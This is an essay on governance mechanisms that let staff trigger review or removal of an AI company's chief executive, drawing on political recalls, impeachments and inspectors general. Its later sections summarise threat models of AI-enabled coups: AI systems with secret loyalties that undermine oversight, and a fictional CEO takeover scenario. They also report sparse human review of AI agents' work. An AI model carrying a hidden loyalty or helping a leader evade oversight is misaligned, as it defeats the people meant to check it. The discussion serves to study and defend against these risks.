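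The low early thresholds still did harm, because the campaigns went on for months. RAND's *Taiwan's Risky No-Holds-Barred Politics* (2025) warns that if parties routinely used mass recalls, candidates would in effect have to win two elections, and good governance would suffer. It also reports that Taiwanese commentators expected the opposition to respond by raising the thresholds. An AI company might also raise its thresholds after one noisy and unjustified petition, which could block a later petition that deserved to succeed.

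High voting thresholds can block a leader's removal in an emergency. On 7 December 2024, South Korea's National Assembly tried to impeach President Yoon Suk Yeol, who had briefly imposed martial law four days earlier. The motion needed votes from 200 of the 300 members. It failed because nearly all of his party stayed away and only 195 members took part. A second motion passed a week later with 204 votes.

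Because votes were measured against all 300 members, staying away had the same effect as voting no. This sort of boycott would also ruin the secrecy of a staff ballot, because if the chief executive's supporters all stayed away, anyone who voted would be revealed as an opponent. A company can avoid this by counting only the votes cast and setting a minimum turnout low enough that a boycott can't easily block the decision. A higher threshold lets a smaller group block a decision, as with the 85% rule in Anthropic's earlier charter.

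### Who votes, and who can see the votes

Under American labour law, if 30% of the employees in a workplace ask for a vote on bringing in or removing a union, a federal agency holds a secret ballot, and a majority of the votes cast decides. A vocal 30% can therefore force a vote, but it can't see how colleagues vote. An AI company could use the same method for a vote on its chief executive.

Secrecy also hides corruption. In 1972, West Germany's parliament voted by secret ballot on replacing the chancellor, Willy Brandt. The motion fell two votes short, and it later emerged that East Germany's secret police had paid at least one member not to support it. A chief executive could similarly promise promotions in exchange for votes. But secrecy also makes such promises less useful, since the executive can't check how each person voted.

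A minimum period of service would stop a faction or a leader from bringing in supporters just before a vote. German employees need six months' service to stand for their works council, an elected body that represents staff, though newer colleagues can usually vote. But if an AI company's staff had doubled in a year and nobody had left, a one-year minimum would exclude half of them. The employees who could still take part would be the longest-serving, who probably own the most stock and are more likely to owe their jobs to the founders.

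A simpler rule would fix the list of voters on the day a petition begins. Anyone hired later couldn't vote, but employees the company dismissed after that day still could. Letting dismissed employees vote matters because the chief executive, unlike most factions, can fire people.

### Grounds, replies and delays

In Britain, voters can petition to recall a member of Parliament (MP) only after misconduct. *Recall petitions* (Sadler, 2025) lists three grounds, any one of which is enough. The first is a prison sentence that survives any appeal. The second is suspension from the House of Commons for at least 10 sitting days, or 14 days in all, after a report from its standards committee. The third is a conviction for false expenses claims. If 10% of the constituency's voters then sign the petition, the MP loses the seat and there is a by-election.

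A rival party can't start a recall petition over how an MP votes. Since a court or the Commons has already dealt with the facts, the threshold can be as low as 10% without inviting much abuse. In 2019 just under 19% of voters in Brecon and Radnorshire signed a petition against their MP, Chris Davies, according to the Hansard Society's *The Brecon and Radnorshire recall petition process*. He was free to stand in the by-election that followed, but he lost.

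The trigger can influence the people who decide whether its conditions are met. Queen Mary University of London's *Recall* quotes a minister, Penny Mordaunt, who worried that the 10-day limit "does not give you a lot of options". A committee that thinks an offence deserves a 12-day suspension may settle for nine days because 12 could end a career. Similarly, if a finding of "serious" misconduct at an AI company automatically led to a removal vote, an investigator who didn't want to bring down the chief executive might write "significant" instead.

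Requiring stated grounds can also protect leaders who should be removed, because the grounds cover only the kinds of misconduct that the drafters thought of. UK Parliament's public petition *Give people power to dismiss MPs* says that voters can't remove an MP who breaks promises or stops listening. The government disagreed in February 2026, saying that the act is working as intended and that there are no plans to add grounds (Parallel Parliament, *Recall Petitions*, 2026). AI companies would need somewhat broader grounds than the British ones, since a chief executive can mislead directors about a dangerous model without committing a crime.

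Letting the chief executive reply is the easiest protection against a false alarm, because he may have one email that disproves the whole complaint. WilmerHale criticised OpenAI's directors for denying Altman this chance, but Sutskever had feared that Altman would stop the discussions if he knew about them. A board can reduce that risk by copying the relevant records before it tells the chief executive anything. It can then show him the complaint, without the names of the people who made it, and give him about a week to answer.

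A waiting period before a vote to remove a leader gives the leader time to reply and everyone time to calm down. Germany's constitution requires 48 hours between a motion to replace the chancellor and the vote. At an AI company, a 30-day wait could be too long if a dangerous model was due for release in three weeks. The delay should therefore apply only to the vote on the leader, and a body like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee should be able to stop the release immediately.

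Without a limit on repeat attempts, a faction could file a new petition every month until the leader gave up. A British Conservative Party rule protected a leader from another confidence vote for a year after winning one. Boris Johnson won in June 2022 by 211 votes to 148, but dozens of ministers and aides resigned a month later and he had to announce his departure. The rule stopped his opponents from voting again but couldn't prevent the resignations, and a similar rule at an AI company wouldn't prevent engineers from quitting.

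A leader could also abuse a one-year limit on repeat complaints by having allies bring a weak complaint and then defeating it, which would block further challenges for the year. The limit should cover only the same complaint and lapse if new evidence appears. Limiting a leader's repeated attempts to return is harder. Some drafters of the American rule on presidents who are unable to serve suggested that a president who had lost in Congress could keep sending notices of recovery, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 1*.

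### Requiring a second body, or a successor

That American rule is Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, which requires one group to act and another to agree. The vice president and eight of the 15 heads of executive departments can declare that the president is unable to do the job, and the vice president takes over immediately. If the president objects, the officials have four days to repeat their declaration. Congress then has 21 days to decide, and the president returns unless two thirds of each house agree with the officials. He also returns if Congress lets the deadline pass, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment* (2021) explains.

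A faction would have to win over the president's appointees and then large majorities in both houses of Congress. Just Security's *How the Twenty-Fifth Amendment Applies Today* (2026) says the reliance on political allies is meant to screen out frivolous or opportunistic attempts. Nobody has used Section 4. This may be because no president has been clearly unable to serve when it would have helped, or because officials won't turn on the person who appointed them. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, only one department head, Betsy DeVos, reportedly supported using it.

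If an AI company copied this design, the chief executive's deputies would decide whether a case could begin, which would probably prevent nearly all cases, justified or not. The amendment lets Congress give the department heads' role to another body, but Murrill notes in *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 5* that Congress has never created one. He adds that the drafters thought the procedure would depend on the good faith of the officials who used it.

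South Korea has used its two-body system for removing officials often enough to show how it can go wrong. The National Assembly can impeach an official by a majority of its members, or a president by two thirds. The official is then suspended until the Constitutional Court rules. Removal requires the votes of six justices, out of nine on a full court.

By March 2025, South Korea's opposition Democratic Party had filed 29 impeachment motions in about two years, more than the country had seen in the previous 74 years. These figures come from Asia Business Daily's *Reflecting on the Eighth Dismissal of an Impeachment Petition*, a column that strongly criticises the party. The Assembly had passed 13 of the motions, and the court had rejected all eight that it had decided. According to the column, the Assembly's side had so little evidence in one case that it asked the court to find some.

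The court prevented wrongful removals, but a faction that mainly wants an official out of the way for three months can succeed even if it loses its case. The head of the state audit board and three prosecutors were out of their jobs for 98 days before the court cleared them. The prime minister, Han Duck-soo, was out for 87 days, though only one justice voted to remove him, as ABC News' *South Korean court overturns impeachment of Prime Minister* reported.

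The same system also removed officials who had done serious wrong. In April 2025 the court voted 8–0 to remove Yoon. It later voted unanimously to remove the head of the national police for his part in the martial law, but took 371 days to do so, according to Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Unanimously Dismisses Commissioner Cho Jiho 9-0*.

This record is a good argument against automatic suspension. An AI company could instead let the reviewing body decide within a few days whether the chief executive should step aside during the review. The company could also adopt the column's main suggestion, an early check to dismiss cases with no evidence. A retired judge could probably check a staff petition this way in a week.

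Germany's parliament can dismiss a chancellor only by electing a successor, a procedure called a constructive vote of no confidence. Groups that share only a dislike of the chancellor therefore can't remove the chancellor this way. The procedure has succeeded once at the federal level, when Helmut Kohl replaced Helmut Schmidt in 1982.

A rule like this would have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023, because it would have required them to find someone who supported their decision before they dismissed Altman. However, a chief executive could protect himself by making sure nobody under him looked ready for the job. It would be safer for the board to have an agreed interim successor at all times, so a justified removal never had to wait for a search.

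### Nine reviewers drawn by lot

A faction that chooses the people who judge a case may not need to misuse any other power. The New Republic's *The (Open)AI Apocalypse is Here* quotes the 2023 letter in which OpenAI employees who wanted Altman back demanded a new board and suggested Bret Taylor as one of its directors. Taylor later helped oversee the review of Altman's dismissal.

Drawing names by lot, as courts do for juries, takes this choice away from both sides. The following illustration uses invented numbers. A company with several thousand employees draws nine of them to decide whether its chief executive should go. A faction with a share *p* of the staff will vote to remove him whatever the evidence shows. If five votes are enough, the faction can decide the case alone when it gets five or more seats. The chance of that is a binomial sum:

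```
P(5 or more) = 126 p^5 (1-p)^4
             +  84 p^6 (1-p)^3
             +  36 p^7 (1-p)^2
             +   9 p^8 (1-p)
             +     p^9
```

In the formula, 126 is the number of ways to choose which five of the nine seats the faction gets, and the other numbers do the same for six, seven, eight and nine seats. If the faction has 20% of the staff, the terms are about 0.0165, 0.0028, 0.0003 and two near zero, which add up to roughly 2%. If it has 40%, the sum is about 27%. Requiring six votes removes the first and largest term, so the chance falls to about 0.3% for a faction with 20% of the staff and about 10% for one with 40%.

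If removal takes six votes, four reviewers loyal to the chief executive can block it.

| Votes needed to remove | Hostile 20% can remove alone | Hostile 40% can remove alone | Loyal 20% can block alone | Loyal 40% can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of nine | 2% | 27% | 2% | 27% |
| Six of nine | 0.3% | 10% | 9% | 52% |

Against a faction of 40%, requiring the extra vote cuts the risk of a false alarm by 17 percentage points but raises the risk of a miss by 25. A larger panel does better: with 25 reviewers and a simple majority of 13, a faction of 40% on either side has only about a 15% chance of deciding the case alone. A larger panel takes more people away from their work and makes leaks more likely, but the company doesn't have to accept more of one kind of error to reduce the other.

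These figures assume that everyone who is drawn serves. If the reviewers are volunteers, the faction's members will be the keenest to serve. Suppose that in a company of 1,000 people, all of a 20% faction volunteers but only a quarter of everyone else does. The faction would then make up half the pool. Its chance of getting at least five seats would rise from 2% to 50%, and its chance of getting at least six would be about 25%. Courts avoid this by making jury service compulsory, and a company could do the same except for people with a conflict of interest.

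The calculation also assumes that each reviewer decides independently. If the faction can persuade one undecided colleague, it needs only four seats to get five votes, and its chances rise to 9% and 52%. In the extreme case where everyone follows whoever speaks first, a faction with 20% of the staff wins 20% of the time, whether the rule requires five votes or all nine. Reviewers should still discuss the evidence, since one of them may be the only person who understands a safety test. But each could privately write down their view before the discussion and vote in secret afterward.

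A random draw can't correct a bias that nearly everyone shares. If 95% of OpenAI's staff had signed the letter for Altman, a panel of nine drawn that week would have had about a 63% chance of being all signers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which is about how AI companies use their own models internally, argues for a board of outside experts rather than employees because outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest and may be more willing to start further inquiries. But under its proposal the company appoints the experts, so a leader could pick friendly ones. A company could instead let staff start the case and draw the judges by lot from a list of outsiders approved by both its board and its staff.

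### What records would settle

No AI company has used a trigger of this kind, so founders who predict constant plotting and employees who predict responsible use are both guessing. The political examples help only a little, because a party gains power by removing its opponents, whereas most engineers would gain nothing from their chief executive's departure and might lose money.

Companies that adopt a trigger could settle much of the dispute by recording how often people use it, on what grounds and with what result. The records should include petitions that fell short of the threshold and leaders who resigned before a vote. Queen Mary University of London cites a House of Commons Library count of more than ten British cases, which includes MPs who left because they expected a petition. A count of completed petitions would miss those MPs. One company would probably have too few cases to show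 a pattern, so several would have to pool their records, perhaps through an outside body that removed the names.

The records would need to include the reviewers' reasons as well as their verdicts, because an acquittal doesn't show whether the accusations were partly true. When South Korea's court cleared the head of the audit board, it found that he had broken the law in two ways, but not seriously, so his accusers had exaggerated but hadn't made everything up. If most petitions followed unpopular launches or pay disputes and investigators found nothing, the founders' fears would look justified. If a sizable share exposed lies about safety tests, the case for a low threshold would be much stronger.

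Misses are harder to count, because a petition that nobody dares to start leaves no record. The misconduct usually comes to light years later, in a lawsuit or a regulator's investigation. The company could then ask former employees what they knew at the time and whether they had considered using the trigger. If many knew about the misconduct but decided that a petition was hopeless, the threshold was probably too high or the ballot not secret enough.

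## Whether leaders can disable the check

A chief executive who fears a petition can weaken the petition process without abolishing it. He can choose who judges the case, decide which documents they see, make staff afraid to talk to them, or control their budget. He can also ask the board to rewrite the petition rule. He may be able to do all of this without breaking the rule or the law.

### DeepMind's bid for its own board

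A staff petition poses little threat to a leader who chooses the people who rule on it, however many employees sign. DeepMind's founders spent years trying to stop Google from deciding alone what happened to their work.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for $600 million, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind’s Autonomy Bid*. In late 2015 the founders began negotiating for more independence. They wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's to control the powerful AI they expected to build. One version had a nine-member board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Neither side could have reached five votes without two of the independents, so control of the board would have depended largely on who chose them.

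The founders also planned to leave if Google refused. They would use $5 billion of outside capital to form what they called a "global interest company", and the investor Reid Hoffman had committed $1 billion. In mid-2017 co-founder Mustafa Suleyman told the whole company at a meeting in the Scottish Highlands that DeepMind would become a separate entity. Weeks later Google sent the proposal back with extensive changes. The talks eventually failed, and the founders never carried out their plan to leave. In 2021 Hassabis reportedly told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

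As the lab's owner, Google had an ordinary reason to refuse. It had paid for the lab and for years of research that it wanted to turn into products. The founders' mistake was probably asking for independence after they had sold the company, when Google no longer needed their agreement.

Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026. A Google spokesperson said he was moving to an expanded role in science and long-term strategy, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026). Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune that Google was not replacing him and that the lab was losing some of its independence. Because the founders never got their board, no independent board member could vote on the change.

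The usual remedy is to let outsiders appoint the judges. For example, a retired judge or a professional body could name a panel within a week of a petition. But outsiders who don't know the field will ask the company for suggestions, and experts may hope to work for the company.

Recusal (keeping the accused leader out of the case) is an easier protection to adopt, but it can make a majority harder to reach. If Dario and Daniela Amodei both stepped aside at Anthropic, five of the seven directors would remain. If a decision required a majority of the whole board, four of those five would have to agree, so the recusal rule should count only the directors who can still take part. It should also bar the accused leader from seeing the file, which California's SB 53 does not do.

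### A right to documents

Independent judges can still reach the wrong answer if the leader controls the information they receive. OpenAI's directors reportedly learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Nothing had stopped them from asking about it beforehand, but they didn't know it was coming.

Inspectors general, who audit programmes and investigate misconduct inside American federal agencies, have a legal right to their agencies' records, but agencies have resisted it. *Federal Inspectors General* (Congressional Research Service, 2014) reports that several of them told a House committee in September 2014 that they had trouble getting information from their own agencies. Some agencies argued that secrecy laws overrode the right, and Congress strengthened it in 2016. An AI company's lawyers could make similar arguments about trade secrets, legal privilege or the security of a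 model, and after a two-year delay most of the models in dispute would have been replaced.

Giving reviewers their own login to the company's records would help, because they wouldn't have to ask anyone who reports to the chief executive for them. Reviewers would still need people who were there to tell them about conversations that nobody wrote down and messages that were automatically deleted, and to point out which of several million files matter.

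### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI could threaten to take away shares that former employees had already earned. Without such a threat, former employees should be good witnesses, because the chief executive can no longer fire them.

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the terms that month. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), she wrote that the agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

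Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity and said it should never have been there. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", in a statement reproduced by Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

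Piper then published documents, signed by Altman, that gave the company broad power over employees' equity. Altman may not have known how his staff would use that power, so the documents don't prove that he lied. But they make his ignorance harder to excuse, since he had approved such an important power.

Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* also reports Altman's other defence, that OpenAI had never enforced the provision. That matters to anyone who might have lost money, but it is weak evidence of whether the threat worked, because the company has no reason to enforce the provision against people who stay quiet. Suppose a former engineer has $2 million in equity and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing it by speaking to an investigator. The expected loss is $200,000, and the engineer gains nothing personally by talking.

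On 23 May 2024 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was also releasing most of them from their promise not to criticise it. The release covered agreements in which only the employee had promised this. OpenAI told Piper it was contacting everyone who had signed its standard agreement.

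Some critics doubted that the release reached everyone. *OpenAI Fallout* points out that anyone still bound could not say so, and suggests that OpenAI left out some prominent safety researchers. It offers no direct evidence, but outsiders had no easy way to check.

A charter could cancel any agreement that stops current or former staff from speaking to a reviewer, and forbid the company from taking back vested shares. Leaders could still punish critics in less visible ways. Staff at a private company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges a sale, so leaders could exclude critics from those sales. Current employees who sign a petition also risk a bad performance review or being included in the next layoff.

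The rule could protect staff who sign by treating any dismissal within a year of signing as retaliation unless the company proves otherwise. Some people would then sign to protect themselves from a dismissal they deserved. The company would have to accept a few such cases, because without the protection staff might be too frightened to sign.

### Lawyers and budgets

A company's lawyers represent the company, not its chief executive, but the chief executive usually has a say in hiring and paying the most senior one. If that lawyer reviews accusations against the chief executive, they are investigating their own boss. There is no well-documented case of an AI company's chief executive using this influence to stop a review. Sutskever believed that OpenAI was probably paying for his lawyers, but nothing in his testimony shows that this changed what he said.

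Leaders can shut down reporting channels by cutting their funding, without dismissing any investigators. In the American government, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a think tank critical of the Trump administration, reports that the administration cut off funds to the council that coordinates inspectors general. The cut closed websites through which whistleblowers could report wrongdoing. The think tank calls it illegal, while a spokesman for the White House budget office said the watchdogs had become corrupt and partisan.

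A company can let reviewers hire their own lawyers with a budget fixed in advance, but a leader can use up that budget. WilmerHale went through more than 30,000 documents in its review of Altman's dismissal. If lawyers read 50 documents an hour and charge $1,000 an hour, that takes 600 hours and costs $600,000 before they interview anyone. At the same rates, a leader could exhaust a $1 million budget by handing over 50,000 irrelevant documents. The reviewers would need a reserve that trustees, not executives, could release.

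The law firm may also go easy on a company that could hire it again. A three-year ban on other work for the company would reduce that temptation, though some of the best firms would probably turn the job down.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Leaders who can amend a rule can disable it without using any of these methods. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This promise was supposed to force the company's leaders to act, but on 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a new version of the policy without it.

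Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It had found the capability levels much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had been slow to act. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, and a RAND report had described the highest level of security as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have kept the pledge by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but that would have violated the spirit of the policy.

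Competition also influenced the decision. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member defended the more flexible approach as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

The new version has safety goals that Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and the company grades its own progress towards them. Anthropic also promises a risk report every three to six months. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the report, but Anthropic appoints them.

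Critics object that Anthropic removed the only promise that left its leaders no choice. In *The pause Anthropic deleted*, Mentat complains that a pause now depends on its leaders' own judgment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, and its leaders would presumably decide whether it had one.

The leadership was free to drop the pledge at about the time when keeping it might have hurt the business, though Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful companies. Anthropic says it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels. Under the version in force in mid-2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had no veto under the policy. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible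 Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July.

The law doesn't prevent this either. SB 53 lets large developers change their safety frameworks as long as they publish the new version with a justification.

The strongest protection is to require the consent of the people whose power a rule change would reduce. For a staff petition, this could mean a secret ballot of all staff. The same requirement would also make drafting mistakes hard to correct. If a company of 1,000 people lets any 100 of them demand a review and then grows to 10,000, the share of staff needed falls from 10% to 1%, and staff may refuse to raise the threshold. Setting the threshold as a percentage avoids this problem, but drafters cannot foresee every problem.

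Leaders can also work around a rule without amending it, for example by leaving a panel's seats empty or moving a project into a subsidiary whose staff have no vote. Requiring a second body's consent does little when the same people sit on both bodies, as most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors do. A one-year waiting period for changes, with none applying to cases already under way, would at least stop a leader from escaping a petition by rewriting the rule after hearing about it.

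### What happened to the inspectors general

American inspectors general have nearly all of these protections by law. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 such inspectors general. They can subpoena documents, hire their own staff, consult independent lawyers and take complaints from employees whose names they must protect. They report to Congress as well as to the head of their agency, who generally cannot stop an audit except in some national security cases. No leading AI company is known to give an internal reviewer this much protection.

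The weak point of federal inspectors general is that the president can dismiss those he appoints for any reason, though he must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons. Congress added the requirement for detailed reasons in 2022. Before that, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), at least one federal court had accepted a notice that cited only the president's loss of confidence.

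On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities". The agencies then cut off the inspectors' access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Congress had received no notice. Grassley and Durbin, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked the president in a letter for the missing reasons for the dismissals.

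The dismissals, which Trump called a common thing to do, had one precedent. Ronald Reagan removed all 15 inspectors general on his first day in office in 1981, though he later renominated five. The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025) notes that inspectors general then kept their posts through later changes of president until 2025. During those transitions, custom had protected them better than the law did.

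Eight of those dismissed sued. CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump* reported that Judge Ana Reyes found in September 2025 that the president had broken the law, but refused to reinstate them. If she had, he could have given proper notice and removed them again 30 days later. By the time she ruled, he had nominated replacements at four of the eight agencies. The case was still open in July 2026.

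The notice period was supposed to give Congress time to object and investigators time to hand over their work. It did neither, because the inspectors general immediately lost access to their offices and nobody restored it. An AI company that copied the rule would have the same problem, since the people who switch off accounts work for the chief executive. The company could treat any removal without the required notice as void. It could also have an outside custodian keep a copy of the evidence and give the reviewer access to it until a court or the trustees rule on the removal.

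Some inspectors general have stronger formal protection. Where a board heads an agency, two thirds of its members must agree to remove the inspector general. At the Postal Service, seven of the nine governors must agree, and they must have a good reason, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). An AI company could require a similar majority of its trustees to approve the dismissal of its head of internal audit. This would sometimes protect a bad auditor. In 2024 President Biden removed an inspector general who was himself under investigation for misconduct.

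The law required good cause to remove Hampton Dellinger, who ran the federal office that protects whistleblowers, but an appeals court let Trump remove him while his lawsuit continued (WBHM, *Trump administration can remove head of federal watchdog agency, appeals court rules*). In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress could not restrict the president's power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (National Law Review, *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor*, 2026).

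These rulings rest on the president's constitutional powers, which a chief executive does not have, so a charter can restrict a chief executive in ways that Congress may be unable to restrict a president. The events of 2025 are better evidence that a late remedy does little good. A judge found that the Justice Department had unlawfully fired Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor, in July 2025. He ordered back pay, but by then she had taken another job, according to CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*. A reviewer who won a similar case against an AI company might get the money after the company had released the model in question.

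Lawfare (2025) predicted that the independence of inspectors general would depend less on legal protections than on whether Congress defended them. Just Security's *Should Inspectors General Be Moved to the Legislative Branch* discusses a proposal to put them under Congress. Similarly, a company's trustees could employ its reviewer. The reviewer would then be harder for leaders to dismiss but might know less about the business, because inspectors general build their expertise by working inside an agency. A reviewer who is employed by the trustees but works inside the company might avoid the worst of both problems.

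### Questions to ask about a trigger

Most of what decides whether leaders control a trigger is in the charter, the bylaws and the employment contracts. A reader who has them can ask:

1. Can the accused leader, or anyone he can dismiss, choose the people who judge the case?
2. Can those people open the company's records themselves?
3. Can current and former staff speak to them without risking their jobs or shares?
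4. Who hires the reviewers' lawyers, and can an executive cut off their money?
5. Who must agree before the rule changes, and can a change affect a case that has already begun?
6. If the company dismisses a reviewer improperly, who keeps the evidence safe until a court rules?
7. If the leaders simply ignore the rule, who can act against them within days?

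## Whether employees keep their influence when AI does their work

A staff petition is useful only if some staff know what their leaders have done, and a threat to resign works only if the company would struggle without the people who leave. AI companies are automating their own research, which could make both conditions harder to meet. A trigger written into a charter today has to account for this, because it could still be in force when the company needs far fewer people.

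### Leaders who need fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators have always needed other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can leak an order, and workers can strike. If AI systems did these jobs and obeyed the leader, he would no longer have to persuade anyone. *AI-Enabled Coups* is mainly concerned with someone seizing control of a country, and it counts the heads of AI companies among the people most likely to try. But a chief executive who only wanted to keep his job could benefit in the same way.

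Singular loyalty is a term for AI systems that openly obey one person or a small group. In one example, a company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management refuses, saying these would harm productivity. The system then carries out orders that the engineers might have refused, although nobody has broken the law or hidden anything.

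A system with a secret loyalty would appear to serve the company while working for someone else. Such a system could ruin a review of the chief executive, since the reviewers would probably use the company's own AI to search its records. In April 2025 the authors thought it would be very difficult to build such a system into a prominent model without colleagues noticing. They expect it to become easier as AI takes over those colleagues' work.

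Exclusive access means that a few leaders can use powerful models that others can't. Researchers currently need the best models to do their jobs. If AI did those jobs, the company would have less reason to give employees access. Employees who had never used the newest model could hardly warn anyone about it.

According to the paper, AI systems probably won't obey leaders unconditionally by default, since there will likely be pressure to make them follow the law and ethical norms too. All three dangers also depend on AI much more capable than anything available when the paper was written.

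AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* is a fictional scenario in which a chief executive uses his company's AI to become the most powerful person on earth. The team's guesses at the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator range from 2% to 20%, assuming that AI systems don't take over by themselves. The story assumes that one company is far ahead of the rest, and that developers can give AI systems the goals they want but others can't reliably check those goals. The team acknowledges that many safety researchers doubt developers will be able to set AI systems' goals this way. It also notes that a chief executive couldn't be sure his systems were loyal to him, so he might not try.

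### Safeguards inside the company

Forethought recommends that AI companies adopt these safeguards, among others:

- Train AI systems to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty, get round the company's security, or weaken the board's or stockholders' oversight of executives.
- Let independent auditors examine the models and their training data for hidden loyalties.
- Apply security rules to the most senior executives, and have different teams control different stages of development.
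- Give the board and employees from several teams access to the most powerful research models, so that no small group of executives has better ones.
- Keep a strong, independent board, and let employees retain influence over development even after AI could replace them.
- Protect whistleblowers, and give them secure ways to report.

The paper doesn't explain how employees would keep their influence. One way would be to build on its suggestion that projects using a lot of computing power should need approval from more people. If a large training run needed the signatures of three researchers from different teams, those researchers could stop it even if AI did all the technical work. The rule would have to prevent the chief executive from choosing the three or replacing one who refused.

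The paper acknowledges that a leader seeking power could remove many of these safeguards. It argues that he would have difficulty removing some of them alone, such as terms in a government contract, and that many people would abuse power only if the opportunity came to them without effort. This is plausible for a leader who drifts into misconduct, but less reassuring about one who plans ahead, because he could weaken the safeguards one at a time and give a business reason for each change.

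### How much of the work AI does now

Anthropic says its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "led" means level four on a scale from zero (no AI involvement) to five (no human involvement), where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level three or above, where AI does at least large portions of a task under close direction. Anthropic found no work at level five.

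Anthropic made these measurements itself, using its own models. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records. It used Claude to study how the tasks were carried out and a separate Claude model to grade the level of automation. The grades may be accurate, but they would be easier to trust if outsiders had also graded a sample.

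Human supervision can also involve very little human attention. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automated system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 a week reached human reviewers. Researchers presumably also look at what their own agents produce, but nobody could read most of it.

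In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decided whether to release a model. When agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had stepped in at least once in more than half of the cases.

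OpenAI's November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that the success rate of the company's agents rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which would explain part of the improvement.

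The November report also has some evidence on how replaceable OpenAI's staff are. When the company asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. In another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Both questions were hypothetical, and researchers who would give up 40% of their team may still badly need the rest.

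People are hardest to replace at deciding which research ideas to try. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers said all the central ideas they identified in the early training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, came from people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. Others complained that agents lack research judgment and produce poor work that needs close checking.

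The closest thing to an outside check comes from METR, a nonprofit that examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to the use of AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. Staff told METR that they mostly used the models as assistants.

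Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check but said publishing the details could help other companies go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

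Together, the figures suggest that AI companies still need their researchers but could probably cope with losing more of them than they could have a year ago.

### What a threat to resign is worth

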